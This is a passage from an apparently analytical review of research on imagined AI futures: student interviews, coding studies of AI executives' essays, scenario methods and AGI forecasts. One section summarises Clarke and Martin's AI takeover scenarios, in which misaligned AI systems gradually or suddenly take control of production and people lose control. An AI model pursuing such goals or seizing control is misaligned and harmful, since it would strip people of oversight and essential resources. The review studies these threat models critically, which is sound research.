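Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them, seven still mentioned it. Students rarely mentioned it when describing good futures, and the few examples included *Her*, which Fergnani and Song had classified as Growth & Decay. In the second wave, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI, but many still found it hard to imagine a future.

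The counts of film references are fairly solid, at least for these students. The gap in detail is harder to assess, because Vicsek and Pinter report no measure of how detailed the answers were or how well the coders agreed. Some of the quotations even suggest the opposite. One student's answer about the negative future, "Like the Matrix!", contains less detail than another student's description of a smart home. The film reference evokes a whole world only because the interviewer has seen the film too. Coders could count the separate people, places, institutions and events in each answer, leaving out anything a film title only implies. Because every student described both futures, 60 people would be enough for a useful comparison.

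Even a measured gap could have other causes. Several students said that films need conflict, and people may find it easier to name harms than benefits on any subject. Asking the same students about good and bad futures for cities or medicine would show whether the gap is specific to AI. The Swiss students in the previous section weren't writing specifically about AI, and more than half of their desirable futures resembled the past. This suggests that the difficulty is at least partly not specific to AI.

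### Whether the interviews support the reviews

The interviews and the 2026 review both found that hopeful futures are vague, but about different things. The students had trouble describing a hopeful future at all. The reviewer found plenty of descriptions, some of them extremely elaborate, but complained that writers didn't explain how to reach the futures they described. Neither source can confirm the other's finding, because the interviews were with students in Budapest and the review covered essays from an English-language forum.

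The two sources also explain the difficulty differently. The reviewer thinks that people agree on disasters more readily than on what makes a good life, because extinction and mass suffering are bad under nearly every set of values. Disagreement about the good life would make it hard for a group to choose a vision, but it wouldn't stop one person from describing the future they prefer in detail. Many students struggled to do so even on their own, which fits Vicsek and Pinter's explanation somewhat better.

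Together, the two sources suggest that hopeful visions exist but haven't reached many people outside a small community, though neither measured how widely such visions are read. A direct test would give half of a new group of students some of the contest stories a week before the interview, and the other half stories of similar length on another subject. If a lack of hopeful stories causes the gap, the first half should describe good futures in more detail, including details that weren't in the stories. The interviewers could also ask how the world reached those futures. If those answers stayed vague but the descriptions improved, the stories would have helped students picture a good future but not explain how it could come about.

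## What do studies of AI executives' essays find?

The 2026 review of hopeful futures criticized company leaders for leaving hard questions open, but gave no count of their essays. Pérez-Urbina scored 14 texts for the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems. The scores rest on one person's coding.

### Nineteen leaders and fourteen texts

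Pérez-Urbina used written rules to decide whose texts to collect. The rules covered the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). They also covered managing partners of the largest venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Pérez-Urbina then added Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because of their influence, bringing the total to 19 people.

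Blog posts, opinion pieces and book chapters were eligible if they had at least 750 words and dated from 2017 or later. A Google search in March 2025 found 32 eligible texts. Pérez-Urbina kept the seven authors who had written the most, judging by total words and number of publication dates, and chose two texts by each, preferring two of different kinds, then texts specifically about AI, then longer ones.

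These selection rules make it hard to pick only the most quotable essays, an advantage over most studies of executives. But they favor people who like writing about AI. They excluded Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because neither had published an eligible text. An average over the other seven authors' texts therefore doesn't describe all 19 leaders.

### How the scores work

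Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark sentences that express trust in technology, for example by promising an almost utopian future, treating technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress, or putting efficiency first. Each has an opposite code for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes record how an author responds to a concern about AI, from admitting a risk to dismissing the concern as ignorance.

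Each code is worth one or two points, which Pérez-Urbina converts to points per 1,000 words. PRO is the total for codes that support the doctrine, and ANTI is the total for codes that oppose it. They produce two scores:

Adherence = PRO − ANTI

Balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

A text with positive Adherence leans toward the doctrine. Balance runs from 0, when all the points are on one side, to 0.5, when they are split equally.

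In Pérez-Urbina's worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress, worth two points each, and four that put efficiency first, worth one point each. Per 1,000 words, that is three sentences of the first kind and two of the second, which contribute (3 × 2) + (2 × 1), or 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2 more, making PRO 10. With an ANTI of 5, Adherence is 5 and Balance is 5/15, or 0.33.

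If every code were worth one point, the ten sentences would contribute 5 points instead of 8. Adherence would then be between 1 and 4.5, depending on which codes made up the other totals. The example would still lean toward the doctrine, but the scores of some texts would change sign. Suppose a 1,000-word essay has three utopian sentences, worth two points each, and five that admit a risk, worth one point each. Its Adherence is 6 − 5 = 1, but with equal weights it would be 3 − 5 = −2.

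Pérez-Urbina gives two points to central beliefs and forceful tactics and one point to milder statements. Other weightings would also be reasonable, and rescoring all 14 texts with one of them would show which results depend on this choice.

The codes for responses to concerns may matter more than the weights. Eight of the ten count as PRO, including refuting a concern and even acknowledging that other people have one. The two ANTI codes are admitting a risk (one point) and proposing a remedy that is not mainly technical (two points). A technical remedy counts for two PRO points, so a leader who admits a risk and then proposes a technical fix scores higher on Adherence than one who never mentions the risk. Suspicion of technical fixes makes sense when the problem is unemployment, but less so when it is a software flaw, since better software may be the right answer.

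### Utopian promises and admitted risks

On average, the texts lean moderately toward the doctrine, but they vary widely. Marc Andreessen's two texts are extreme and one-sided in its favor, while Amodei's 2023 remarks to the AI Safety Summit in Britain lean heavily the other way.

In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promises a near-utopian future and treats technology as the driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina sees this pairing as a persuasive strategy and gives a convincing example from Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, in which the promise and the account of history support each other. Altman promises that everyone's life can become better than anyone's is now, then describes human history as a long process of learning to turn sand into computer chips and chips into AI.

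The count of ten is weaker evidence of a strategy because the two ideas are also the most common codes for trust in technology. If each appeared in 12 of the 14 texts, they would have to appear together in at least ten, even if no author connected them. A better test would be whether they occur in neighboring sentences more often than expected by chance.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admits a risk and then makes a move that favors the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina concludes that leaders often admit risks as a preamble to promoting more technology. But the coding scheme makes such a result likely, since it counts eight of the nine other responses as favorable. Also, if one favorable follow-up is enough for a text to count, a text that admits many risks will probably qualify even if its author usually responds in some other way.

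A more informative measure would be the share of all admitted risks that authors follow with a favorable move, with technical remedies counted separately from dismissals. Proposing better tests in response to a worry about dangerous models is quite different from calling the worry foolish.

### Did leaders change after ChatGPT?

Adherence rose between the earlier and the later text for five of the seven authors. Pérez-Urbina links the rise to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and a political turn from safety toward innovation after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

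| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Newspaper opinion piece, July 2024 | Essay on personal website, September 2024 | 9.51 to 55.15 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Summit remarks, 2023 | Essay on personal website, 2024 | Rises |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Newsletter essay, June 2023 | Newsletter manifesto, October 2023 | Rises |
| Vinod Khosla, investor | Blog post, 2017 | Essay on firm's website, 2024 | −0.94 to 32.38 |
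| Sundar Pichai, Google | Newspaper opinion piece, 2020 | Company blog post, 2025 | −6.35 to 28.83 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Book chapter, 2023 | Magazine article, 2024 | Falls |
| Hemant Taneja, investor | Book chapter, 2018 | Book chapter, 2022 | Does not rise |

Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT's release and one from after it, so the evidence for a change in individual leaders comes only from these two. Both of Taneja's texts came before the release, and the other four leaders' texts all came after. Even the count of five out of seven isn't surprising, since seven coin tosses produce five or more heads 23 percent of the time.

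The preference for two texts of different kinds gave the corpus variety, but it also meant that most authors' later text had a different format or audience from the earlier one. Altman's score rose by 46 points in the two months between a newspaper article about who will control AI and an essay about the prosperity it will bring. Pichai's rose by 35 points in five years and Khosla's by 33 in seven. If a new subject and venue can change a score that much in two months, they could also explain the slower changes.

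Pérez-Urbina also points out that four of the five texts with the most utopian promises date from after ChatGPT's release. However, ten of all 14 texts date from that period. If dates were unrelated to content, at least four of the top five would still come from that period 55 percent of the time.

Adherence alone doesn't show the separate PRO and ANTI totals, but a reader can calculate them from the published scores because PRO + ANTI equals the absolute value of Adherence divided by (1 − 2 × Balance). Altman's Balance fell from 0.30 to 0.09 as PRO rose from about 17 to 61 points per 1,000 words and ANTI barely changed, from about 7 to 6. Pichai's Balance fell from 0.43 to 0.18 as PRO rose from about 20 to 37 and ANTI fell from about 26 to 8. Altman's second text was therefore far more enthusiastic than his first but had almost as many points for caution per 1,000 words, while Pichai's was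 more enthusiastic and much less cautious.

The extreme scores are probably more reliable than those near zero. If a second reader rejected a third of the PRO points for *The Intelligence Age*, its Adherence would still be about 35, higher than Khosla's 2024 score. Khosla's 2017 score of −0.94 could change sign if a reader recoded a sentence or two.

Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts by one author may differ because of their audience, purpose or timing rather than because the author's convictions changed. A high Balance isn't necessarily a virtue, since a text can give equal space to both sides and still mislead. Pérez-Urbina also acknowledges that the leaders may not consciously hold the doctrine, that the group is centered on the United States, and that the study can't show whether the texts influence anyone. Pérez-Urbina presents the paper as an argument against the doctrine by "a concerned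 techno-optimist". The test would be fairer if the coders didn't share that aim and didn't know who wrote each text.

### Company visions as sociotechnical imaginaries

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two of the same texts more closely: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024, about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, about 10,000 words). Barkett argues that both essays use the same four rhetorical moves to project a sociotechnical imaginary.

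Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, developed the concept mainly for nations and applied it, for example, to South Korea's plans for nuclear energy. They define it as a vision that people hold collectively, institutions stabilize, and somebody performs in public. Extending the concept to companies needs some justification, because governments draw authority from elections, territory and force, while OpenAI and Anthropic draw it from capital and technical skill.

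Barkett's justification is that a company's vision, like a government's, can limit which futures people consider possible and make one institution seem the natural leader. Unlike governments, which voters can remove, OpenAI and Anthropic can define the future without comparable accountability to the public.

Barkett accepts that an essay alone is evidence only of an imaginary's public performance, and so describes the two essays as attempts to establish one. Showing that they succeeded would require evidence about readers.

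A simpler explanation is that the essays are public relations. Talk of inevitability may reassure investors, and talk of curing disease may reassure regulators. Barkett considers this true but incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of steward of humanity's future, which the executives then appear to fill. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays are only public relations, but if they create authority, Barkett thinks companies should have to argue for their interests in public forums, on equal terms with everyone else. Both explanations predict much the same essays, so a closer reading won't show which is right. Evidence that legislators adopted the executives' framing after the essays appeared would help more.

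### Testing the four moves

Barkett defines the moves as follows:

- Self-exemption: the author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- Teleological naturalization: AGI appears as the next stage of history, not as the result of decisions and investments.
- Qualified acknowledgment: the author concedes a risk but absorbs it into the optimistic account.
- Implicit indispensability: the company seems essential to the good future, though the author doesn't present it as a business with interests.

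The case for self-exemption is strong in Amodei's essay. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then describes radical progress against disease and poverty. Altman's essay is a poor match. Barkett cites Altman's admission that the story will not be entirely positive, but Altman is conceding a risk there, which is already the definition of qualified acknowledgment, and he doesn't disclaim prophecy. On this evidence, the essays share only three of the four moves.

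Naturalization describes Altman's essay well. He lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts an Intelligence Age next, as if nobody had to choose it. Amodei's essay is harder to classify, but two of its statements support Barkett's reading. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI seems inevitable, along with many of its benefits, and that humanity was already heading toward democracy, at least as a "statistical tendency".

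On politics, however, Barkett makes the essay sound more confident than it is. Barkett describes its "eternal 1991" as a permanent triumph of liberal democracy that AGI will ensure. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think AI will structurally favor democracy and peace, and calls democracy's triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Amodei uses the phrase "eternal 1991" only after saying that a coalition of democracies would have to secure the supply of chips, gain military superiority and persuade other countries to join. Amodei then writes that this "could optimistically lead" to a world where democracies keep the upper hand. Later, Amodei suggests that AI may favor democracy everywhere, but again only if democracies control the most powerful systems.

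Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary hedging by asking whether an author's opening caution narrows the claims that follow, and finds that Amodei's doesn't. On qualified acknowledgment, Barkett finds that the risks both authors concede have no effect on the structure of their essays. Yet Amodei is more confident about biology than about economic growth, and less confident still about governance. Amodei calls it a "dream scenario" for sub-Saharan Africa to reach China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years, and says this won't happen by default. These qualifications do limit the claims, even though the essay as a whole remains very hopeful.

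Altman's essay contains more warnings than the "single concession to risk" that Barkett mentions. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) notes that Altman also expects disruption in the labor market, a passage that Barkett discusses elsewhere. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman also warns that scarce AI could cause wars and become a tool for the rich. These warnings are still good examples of turning a risk into a reason to build more of what OpenAI needs, because Altman's remedy for scarcity is cheaper computing power.

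Implicit indispensability is the hardest move to test, because Barkett partly infers it from what the executives leave out. Barkett reports that Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice and that neither executive mentions competitors, but Amodei names Anthropic at least three times and praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A word search would have caught the miscount. The bigger problem is with the interpretation. If naming the company promotes it, and leaving it out makes it seem indispensable, then nothing an executive writes could count against the claim. Barkett would need to specify in advance what an essay without this move would look like.

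Pérez-Urbina's reading of *Machines of Loving Grace* also differs from Barkett's. Pérez-Urbina uses it as an example of "Benign Techno-Optimism", which tempers utopian hopes with non-technical remedies and doubts that technology inevitably brings progress. Barkett considers the essay's concessions part of its persuasive technique. The two roughly agree about *The Intelligence Age*. This contrast suggests that cautious essays are harder to code than triumphant ones, though it isn't a proper test of reliability because they used different categories.

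A rule for conditional claims could settle part of the disagreement. If an author writes that democracy could prevail if governments take certain steps, coders should record the condition along with the outcome. They would then have less reason to treat the sentence as a prophecy, but they still wouldn't know whether the author's caution is sincere. Pérez-Urbina suspects that even benign optimism could protect the industry from stronger criticism, and recommends checking companies' words against their lobbying, product design and treatment of workers.

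### From two essays to a claim about companies

Barkett's most ambitious claim is that the shared moves come partly from the position OpenAI and Anthropic occupy. The two companies compete, and their leaders differ in style and attitude to risk, so they have reasons to offer the public different visions. Because the essays are still similar in structure, Barkett infers that something about a leading AGI company's position inclines its chief executive to write this kind of essay.

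Barkett doesn't rule out that the executives might have imitated each other, coordinated, or responded to the same market pressures. Competitors in a young industry can also gain by telling the same story, because it makes the whole field look credible. Barkett argues only that such explanations are probably incomplete, because the essays are similar despite obvious differences in style.

Barkett identified the four rhetorical moves by looking for what two essays had in common, so finding them in both was guaranteed. Two essays can also share many moves by chance. If hopeful essays about technology draw on 40 possible moves, and each move appears in half of such essays at random, any two essays will share about ten. To learn whether Barkett's four are more than a coincidence, researchers would have to define them first and then look for them in new texts.

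The essays' similarities may also come from their genre. Barkett deliberately compared two essays of the same type, both addressed to the general public, so that differences in format wouldn't distort the comparison. That makes sense for explaining why texts differ, but it can't rule out the shared format as a reason they are alike. Anyone who describes a wonderful future for a general audience may admit some risks, sound modest and present the outcome as the next chapter of history.

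Pérez-Urbina's corpus allows a better comparison, between two texts Amodei produced while leading Anthropic. His 2023 summit remarks leaned heavily against the doctrine, but his text from a year later was very different. His position may still have some influence, but the occasion clearly matters a great deal.

Barkett limits the claim to companies that combine an especially strong emphasis on safety, a public role in policy, a place at the technical frontier, and claims that civilization is at stake. Barkett knows of no company outside these two that fits, and thinks the lack of a counterexample makes the narrower claim easier to defend, but it also makes the claim almost impossible to test. The description is also partly circular, because claiming that civilization is at stake is part of the rhetoric that the companies' position is supposed to explain. Another difficulty is that the argument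 requires the companies to differ in their attitudes to risk, so that the similarity is surprising, but to share an emphasis on safety, so that their position explains it.

A stronger design would compare hopeful essays by AI executives with hopeful essays by people who don't run AI companies, and would include texts that each group wrote for other occasions, such as testimony to a legislature. If the moves appeared mostly in hopeful essays, regardless of who wrote them, genre would be the better explanation. If executives used them on every occasion and other people rarely did, Barkett's explanation would be better.

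### Executives compared with their critics

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) partly makes such a comparison by including authors from outside the industry. It uses one text for each of three positions on AI risk. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents people who want faster development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, represents those who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars concerned with present harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

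Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, under four headings:

| Heading | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the future like? | Superintelligent AI could destroy humanity | Growth and abundance continue without limit | Communities shape technology and can refuse it |
| Who wins and who loses? | Whoever controls AI gains briefly; then everyone loses | Builders lead, and markets benefit everyone | Elites gain at the expense of marginalized groups |
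| What role does technology play? | It can bring great progress or destruction | It can solve any material problem | It is political and should serve community needs |
| Can people change course? | Yes, if countries act together soon | Progress follows if governments don't obstruct it | Yes, through grassroots resistance and reform |

The questions are the most reusable part of the study. Coders could ask "Who wins and who loses?" of an executive's essay, a critic's manifesto or a contest story, and turn the answers into a list of groups.

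Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's solution. But they set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so they had assumed part of the answer. Their definition of determinism is also so broad that it covers a doctor who warns that an infection will spread without antibiotics, and almost anyone who recommends a policy to prevent some harm. They even apply the label to DAIR, which they say explicitly challenges deterministic accounts.

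A clearer code would have three values: the outcome is fixed whatever people do, it is fixed unless they act, or it is open. All three texts would probably be coded as "fixed unless they act", judging by Oldenburg and Papyshev's descriptions. This would still be an interesting similarity between groups that disagree about nearly everything else. The similarity would also weaken Barkett's argument, because MIRI and DAIR don't sell AI and so can't have started writing this way from running a leading AGI company.

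The three texts differ in kind as well as in viewpoint. DAIR's is a research philosophy, so it discusses how researchers should work with communities and has less reason to describe the distant future. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a "snapshot" of current narratives, not a full review. Because the study uses only one text for each position, it can illustrate the positions but can't show how much people who hold the same position differ.

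### Essays and speeches the studies miss

The three studies overlap. Together they include 19 readings of 16 different texts, 14 of which are by executives or investors. Two of the studies include Andreessen's manifesto, and *Articulating the Future*, a master's thesis (Yeomans, 2026), also analyzes it. Repeated study can show whether researchers interpret a text alike, but it provides no evidence about leaders whose texts nobody has coded.

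The most recent executive text in any of the three studies dates from February 2025. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes his view that the future can be "vastly better than the present" and that scientific progress is the biggest driver of progress overall. Pérez-Urbina would probably code the first statement as a utopian promise and might code the second as treating technology as the driver of progress. The two ideas therefore seem to still appear together in at least one later essay.

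Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* fits Barkett's pattern less well. It openly sets out OpenAI's goals, so talk of humanity doesn't obscure the company's role. Barkett could reply that the essay still makes OpenAI seem indispensable, but it would be doing so explicitly, not implicitly as in the pattern.

Pérez-Urbina's rules also exclude most speech, where executives make some of their boldest claims. Fortune (2026) reports Altman's prediction that by late 2028 data centers could contain more cognitive capacity than all the people outside them. He also expects company heads, presidents and leading scientists to become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. A researcher would learn more about how Altman thinks AI will affect human authority from those remarks than from *The Intelligence Age*, but would need transcripts and a separate code for answers that an interviewer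 prompted.

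## What do reviews of AI forecasts and policy scenarios find?

Altman's prediction for 2028 is one of many claims about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. Reviewers have compared these claims and their accompanying scenarios by purpose, assumption, definition and date. Few reviewers counted anything, and the most careful count covers what researchers use scenarios for rather than which futures the scenarios describe.

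### What computer scientists use scenarios for

That count comes from Barnett and colleagues, who wanted to know why computer scientists use scenarios and how much they involve the public. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 whose title or abstract contained one of twelve terms, such as "scenario building", "speculative design" or "what-if scenario". They added four papers by hand, for a total of 555. They removed 436 after reading the abstracts and another 60 after reading the full texts, which left 59.

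The most common reason for removing a paper was that it used the word "scenario" in a different sense. For example, engineers who test a self-driving car on a fixed list of traffic situations call their work "scenario-based".

Barnett and colleagues found six names for the method in the 59 papers. The most common was "speculative design", with 33. All six were among the search terms, and a paper whose title and abstract mentioned only "design fiction" could not have entered the corpus. The result therefore shows which of the chosen terms are popular, but not how many names the method has.

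They then gave each paper one main purpose:

| Main purpose | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what people need and value | 22 | 37% | How older adults want a voice assistant to give health information |
| Help marginalized groups imagine future technology | 12 | 20% | Young Black adults designing their own futures |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | 17% | Computing students working with the series *Black Mirror* |
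| Anticipate threats | 10 | 17% | Deceptive designs in augmented reality |
| Explore reactions to a novel technology | 5 | 8% | A contraceptive implant with a microchip |

AI was the subject of 12 of the 22 papers on needs and values, but only one of the 12 papers that aimed to help marginalized groups imagine the future. These small numbers suggest that computer scientists more often ask people to react to AI than invite them to imagine it from the start.

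Barnett and colleagues measured participation on a four-level scale. In 21 papers, researchers only consulted people, for instance by having them rate finished scenarios. In 13, participants could change scenarios that the researchers had drafted. In 17, participants helped create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. In just five, participants ran the process and controlled its outcome. The remaining three involved nobody but their authors.

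People without professional expertise wrote or evaluated the scenarios in 64 percent of the papers, but had real control in 8 percent. The field can look open or closed depending on which figure is quoted, so a participation rate should specify the level of participation.

Barnett and colleagues observe that papers meant to empower marginalized groups tend to involve more participation. This partly follows from their definition of that purpose as empowering a group "through speculative and participatory methods", since a paper with little participation was unlikely to qualify.

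### Takeover scenarios that differ in one assumption

Comparing the futures themselves requires codes for what each author assumes. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, did this for seven well-known accounts of AI takeover, by which they mean a future where AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards make the most important decisions. They found that three variables were enough to tell the seven apart:

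- Speed: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly or grow gradually.
- Number: whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- Alignment: which unwanted goals the AI has, and how it got them. Its developers may have trained it toward the wrong goal, or it may have picked up a different goal from the one they trained it on.

Reducing alignment to those two origins gives eight combinations, and the scenarios fill seven of them:

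| | Developers chose the wrong goal | AI picked up another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, one system | Brain in a box | Brain in a box (second version) |
| Sudden, many systems | Flash economy | None |
| Gradual, one system | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| Gradual, many systems | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

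The three scenarios that share a cell differ in how closely the training goal matches what people want. In "What failure looks like, part 1", developers train AI on measures such as reported crime, which roughly track something people care about. In "Production web", they train it simply to maximize output.

"Flash economy" and "Production web", both by the researcher Andrew Critch, differ mainly in speed. In each, many AI systems take over industrial production, maximize output, and eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. In "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months. People get free housing and food in the first year, but by the second they can no longer resist. "Production web" takes longer, so people have more chances to notice the danger, repair the systems or regulate them.

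An author who gives people extra time has to explain why they don't use it. In a follow-up, Clarke and Martin found this pattern across the set. If AI ability jumps suddenly, the writer doesn't have to explain why nobody intervened, but does need an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity starting with almost no resources. If change is slow, a weaker AI is enough because people have already handed it factories and money, but the writer has to assume that commercial or military competition keeps them deploying it despite the warnings. Coders should therefore expect these assumptions to occur together. If slow change and fierce competition appear in the same ten scenarios, they may reflect a single choice by the writers.

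Some scenarios differ in ways that barely show in the plot. The two versions of "Brain in a box" differ only in the origin of the AI's goal, and Clarke and Martin doubt that this would change how events unfold. Coders who read only the story would have little basis for choosing between the two versions.

Clarke and Martin chose these scenarios because they were prominent, so their table doesn't cover every way AI could cause a catastrophe. In a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance, respondents assigned about half of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to three of the scenarios ("Brain in a box" and both parts of "What failure looks like"). They assigned another quarter to war and misuse, which are not takeovers. The remaining quarter went to "other", but some of the scenarios respondents described there were variations on the same three.

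### The background of existential risk papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied the assumptions in academic papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI escapes control and threatens humanity as a whole. They compared the papers' definitions of AI, their estimates of time and probability, and the economic, material and political conditions they discuss. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

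They report that many authors define AI by comparing it with people, often through games and tests. A "considerable proportion" associate dangerous AI with consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Estimates of probabilities and dates are "very widespread", and one author puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent. Almost none of the papers discuss chips, investment, ownership or the political climate.

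The last finding is the most interesting, but a number would have made it much stronger. Bareis and colleagues could have had two readers code the 81 papers with a coding sheet, then reported how many papers mention the supply of chips and how often the readers agreed. They published the list of papers, so another team could still do this.

Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed journals for their quality standards, but acknowledged that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Most of the takeover scenarios in the table above first appeared online. Clarke and Martin's follow-up is largely about the conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing, including competition between companies, regulators who side with industry, and governments that ignore warnings, though it contains little about chips or electricity. The neglect of economic and political conditions may therefore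 be worse in the journals than in the debate as a whole.

Bareis and colleagues also call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" and not plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. If an author never mentions chips, a critic can reasonably ask them to fill that gap in the argument, but the gap doesn't show that the outcome is implausible. Arguments against machine consciousness don't affect every paper either, since an AI could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, and none of Clarke and Martin's three variables depends on consciousness.

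### What forecasters are forecasting

Changing the definition used in a forecast can move the predicted date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models for RAND, an American research organization. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. A coder who labeled both answers "AGI forecast" would mistake this difference in definitions for a dispute between optimists and pessimists.

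The review also defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently. In its summary, the term means machines that outperform people at every task, but in a later chapter it means systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The summary's standard is far higher, so a reader who wants to compare the 2047 forecast with another needs to know which definition the respondents had in mind.

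Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three events: an AI system with a given ability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events. Coders could use the three events as the values of one code and apply it before recording any date.

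The wording of a question affects open answers as well as dates. Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts how AI will have changed life by 2040, and what people are most likely to gain and lose. The 166 who chose to answer produced five themes:

- People will have to rethink what it means to be human.
- Societies must restructure or replace established institutions.
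- AI could greatly weaken human skills, judgment and relationships.
- The main danger comes from how people use AI, not from AI itself.
- AI will bring important benefits, especially in education, research and medicine.

The experts discussed both gains and losses, as requested. The question gave the two equal weight, so it is more informative that a large share mentioned the gains briefly and then wrote mostly about their fears. The summary has no figures for the individual themes, only phrases such as "a share" and "a large share".

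The themes also mix different kinds of claim. "AI will bring benefits" is a forecast, "societies must restructure" is a recommendation, and "the main danger comes from people" is a judgment about causes. One expert could hold all three views, so counting experts per theme would not show how the group divides.

### Gaps in forecasting methods

A more basic weakness of AGI forecasts is that nobody can yet score them. Accurate forecasts on short, well-defined questions don't necessarily mean accurate forecasts about AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed.

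They list other problems too. Most of the influential models are each the work of a single person or team, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. Small changes in uncertain inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, can shift a model's date by decades. Developers train AI to do well on the same tests that forecasters use to track progress. Some people who bet on AGI's arrival also own shares in AI companies. Forecasts can influence what they predict, for example by attracting investment that speeds up AI development.

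Despite all this, Sarma and colleagues rate the shared shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal, though they rate any particular year as a weak one. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The median on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for a less demanding definition. Forecasts from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

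The reviewers' case for the movement depends on the three methods being independent, but they are only partly independent. Everyone involved saw the same new AI systems, and many read each other's forecasts. The reviewers concede that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. When the three methods move together, they therefore provide fewer than three separate pieces of evidence. The movement still shows that informed people changed their minds, which a content analyst would want to record.

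The review is itself an expert synthesis, and its authors say it is not systematic. Language models drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, using what they had learned in training. The drafts cited some papers that didn't exist, and the researchers checked every citation against its source. Those checks should have caught the invented papers, but they couldn't identify relevant papers that neither the researchers nor the models had thought of. Written search rules like those of Barnett and colleagues would have let another team look for such missing papers.

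Despite having "scenario analysis" in its title, the review focuses on numerical methods and gives little space to narrative scenarios, so it is more useful for studying the predicted dates in AI futures than the narratives around them.

### Assumptions shared by a whole set

Governments and research groups often publish scenarios in sets, and readers naturally notice how the scenarios in a set differ. In the earlier of its two sets, for example, Britain's Government Office for Science varied AI's capability, ownership and safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context.

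Features shared by every scenario in a set are harder to notice than those that vary. Both British sets end in 2030, so they cannot include changes that would take longer. A government could use them to plan for sudden job losses, but not for a generation that grows up without expecting to work. No single scenario looks incomplete, because the others all end at the same point.

Setting several collections side by side makes such choices visible:

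| | British government scenarios | Takeover scenarios in Clarke and Martin | Views of AGI's arrival in Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's progress | Varies; one early scenario is called "AI Disappoints" | Always reaches broad, highly independent AI | Varies in speed, but investment and improvement continue |
| Result for people | Varies | People always lose control | Left open |
| Period | Always ends in 2030 | No fixed date | From the late 2020s to the 2050s or later |

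In the other two columns, unlike in "AI Disappoints", AI keeps improving. Both groups of reviewers acknowledge this. Clarke and Martin note that all seven scenarios involve highly independent, generally capable AI, and they ask for more scenarios about narrower systems. Sarma and colleagues say that they largely assume current trends will persist and don't develop the case where progress stalls. Less careful authors may not realize they are making this assumption.

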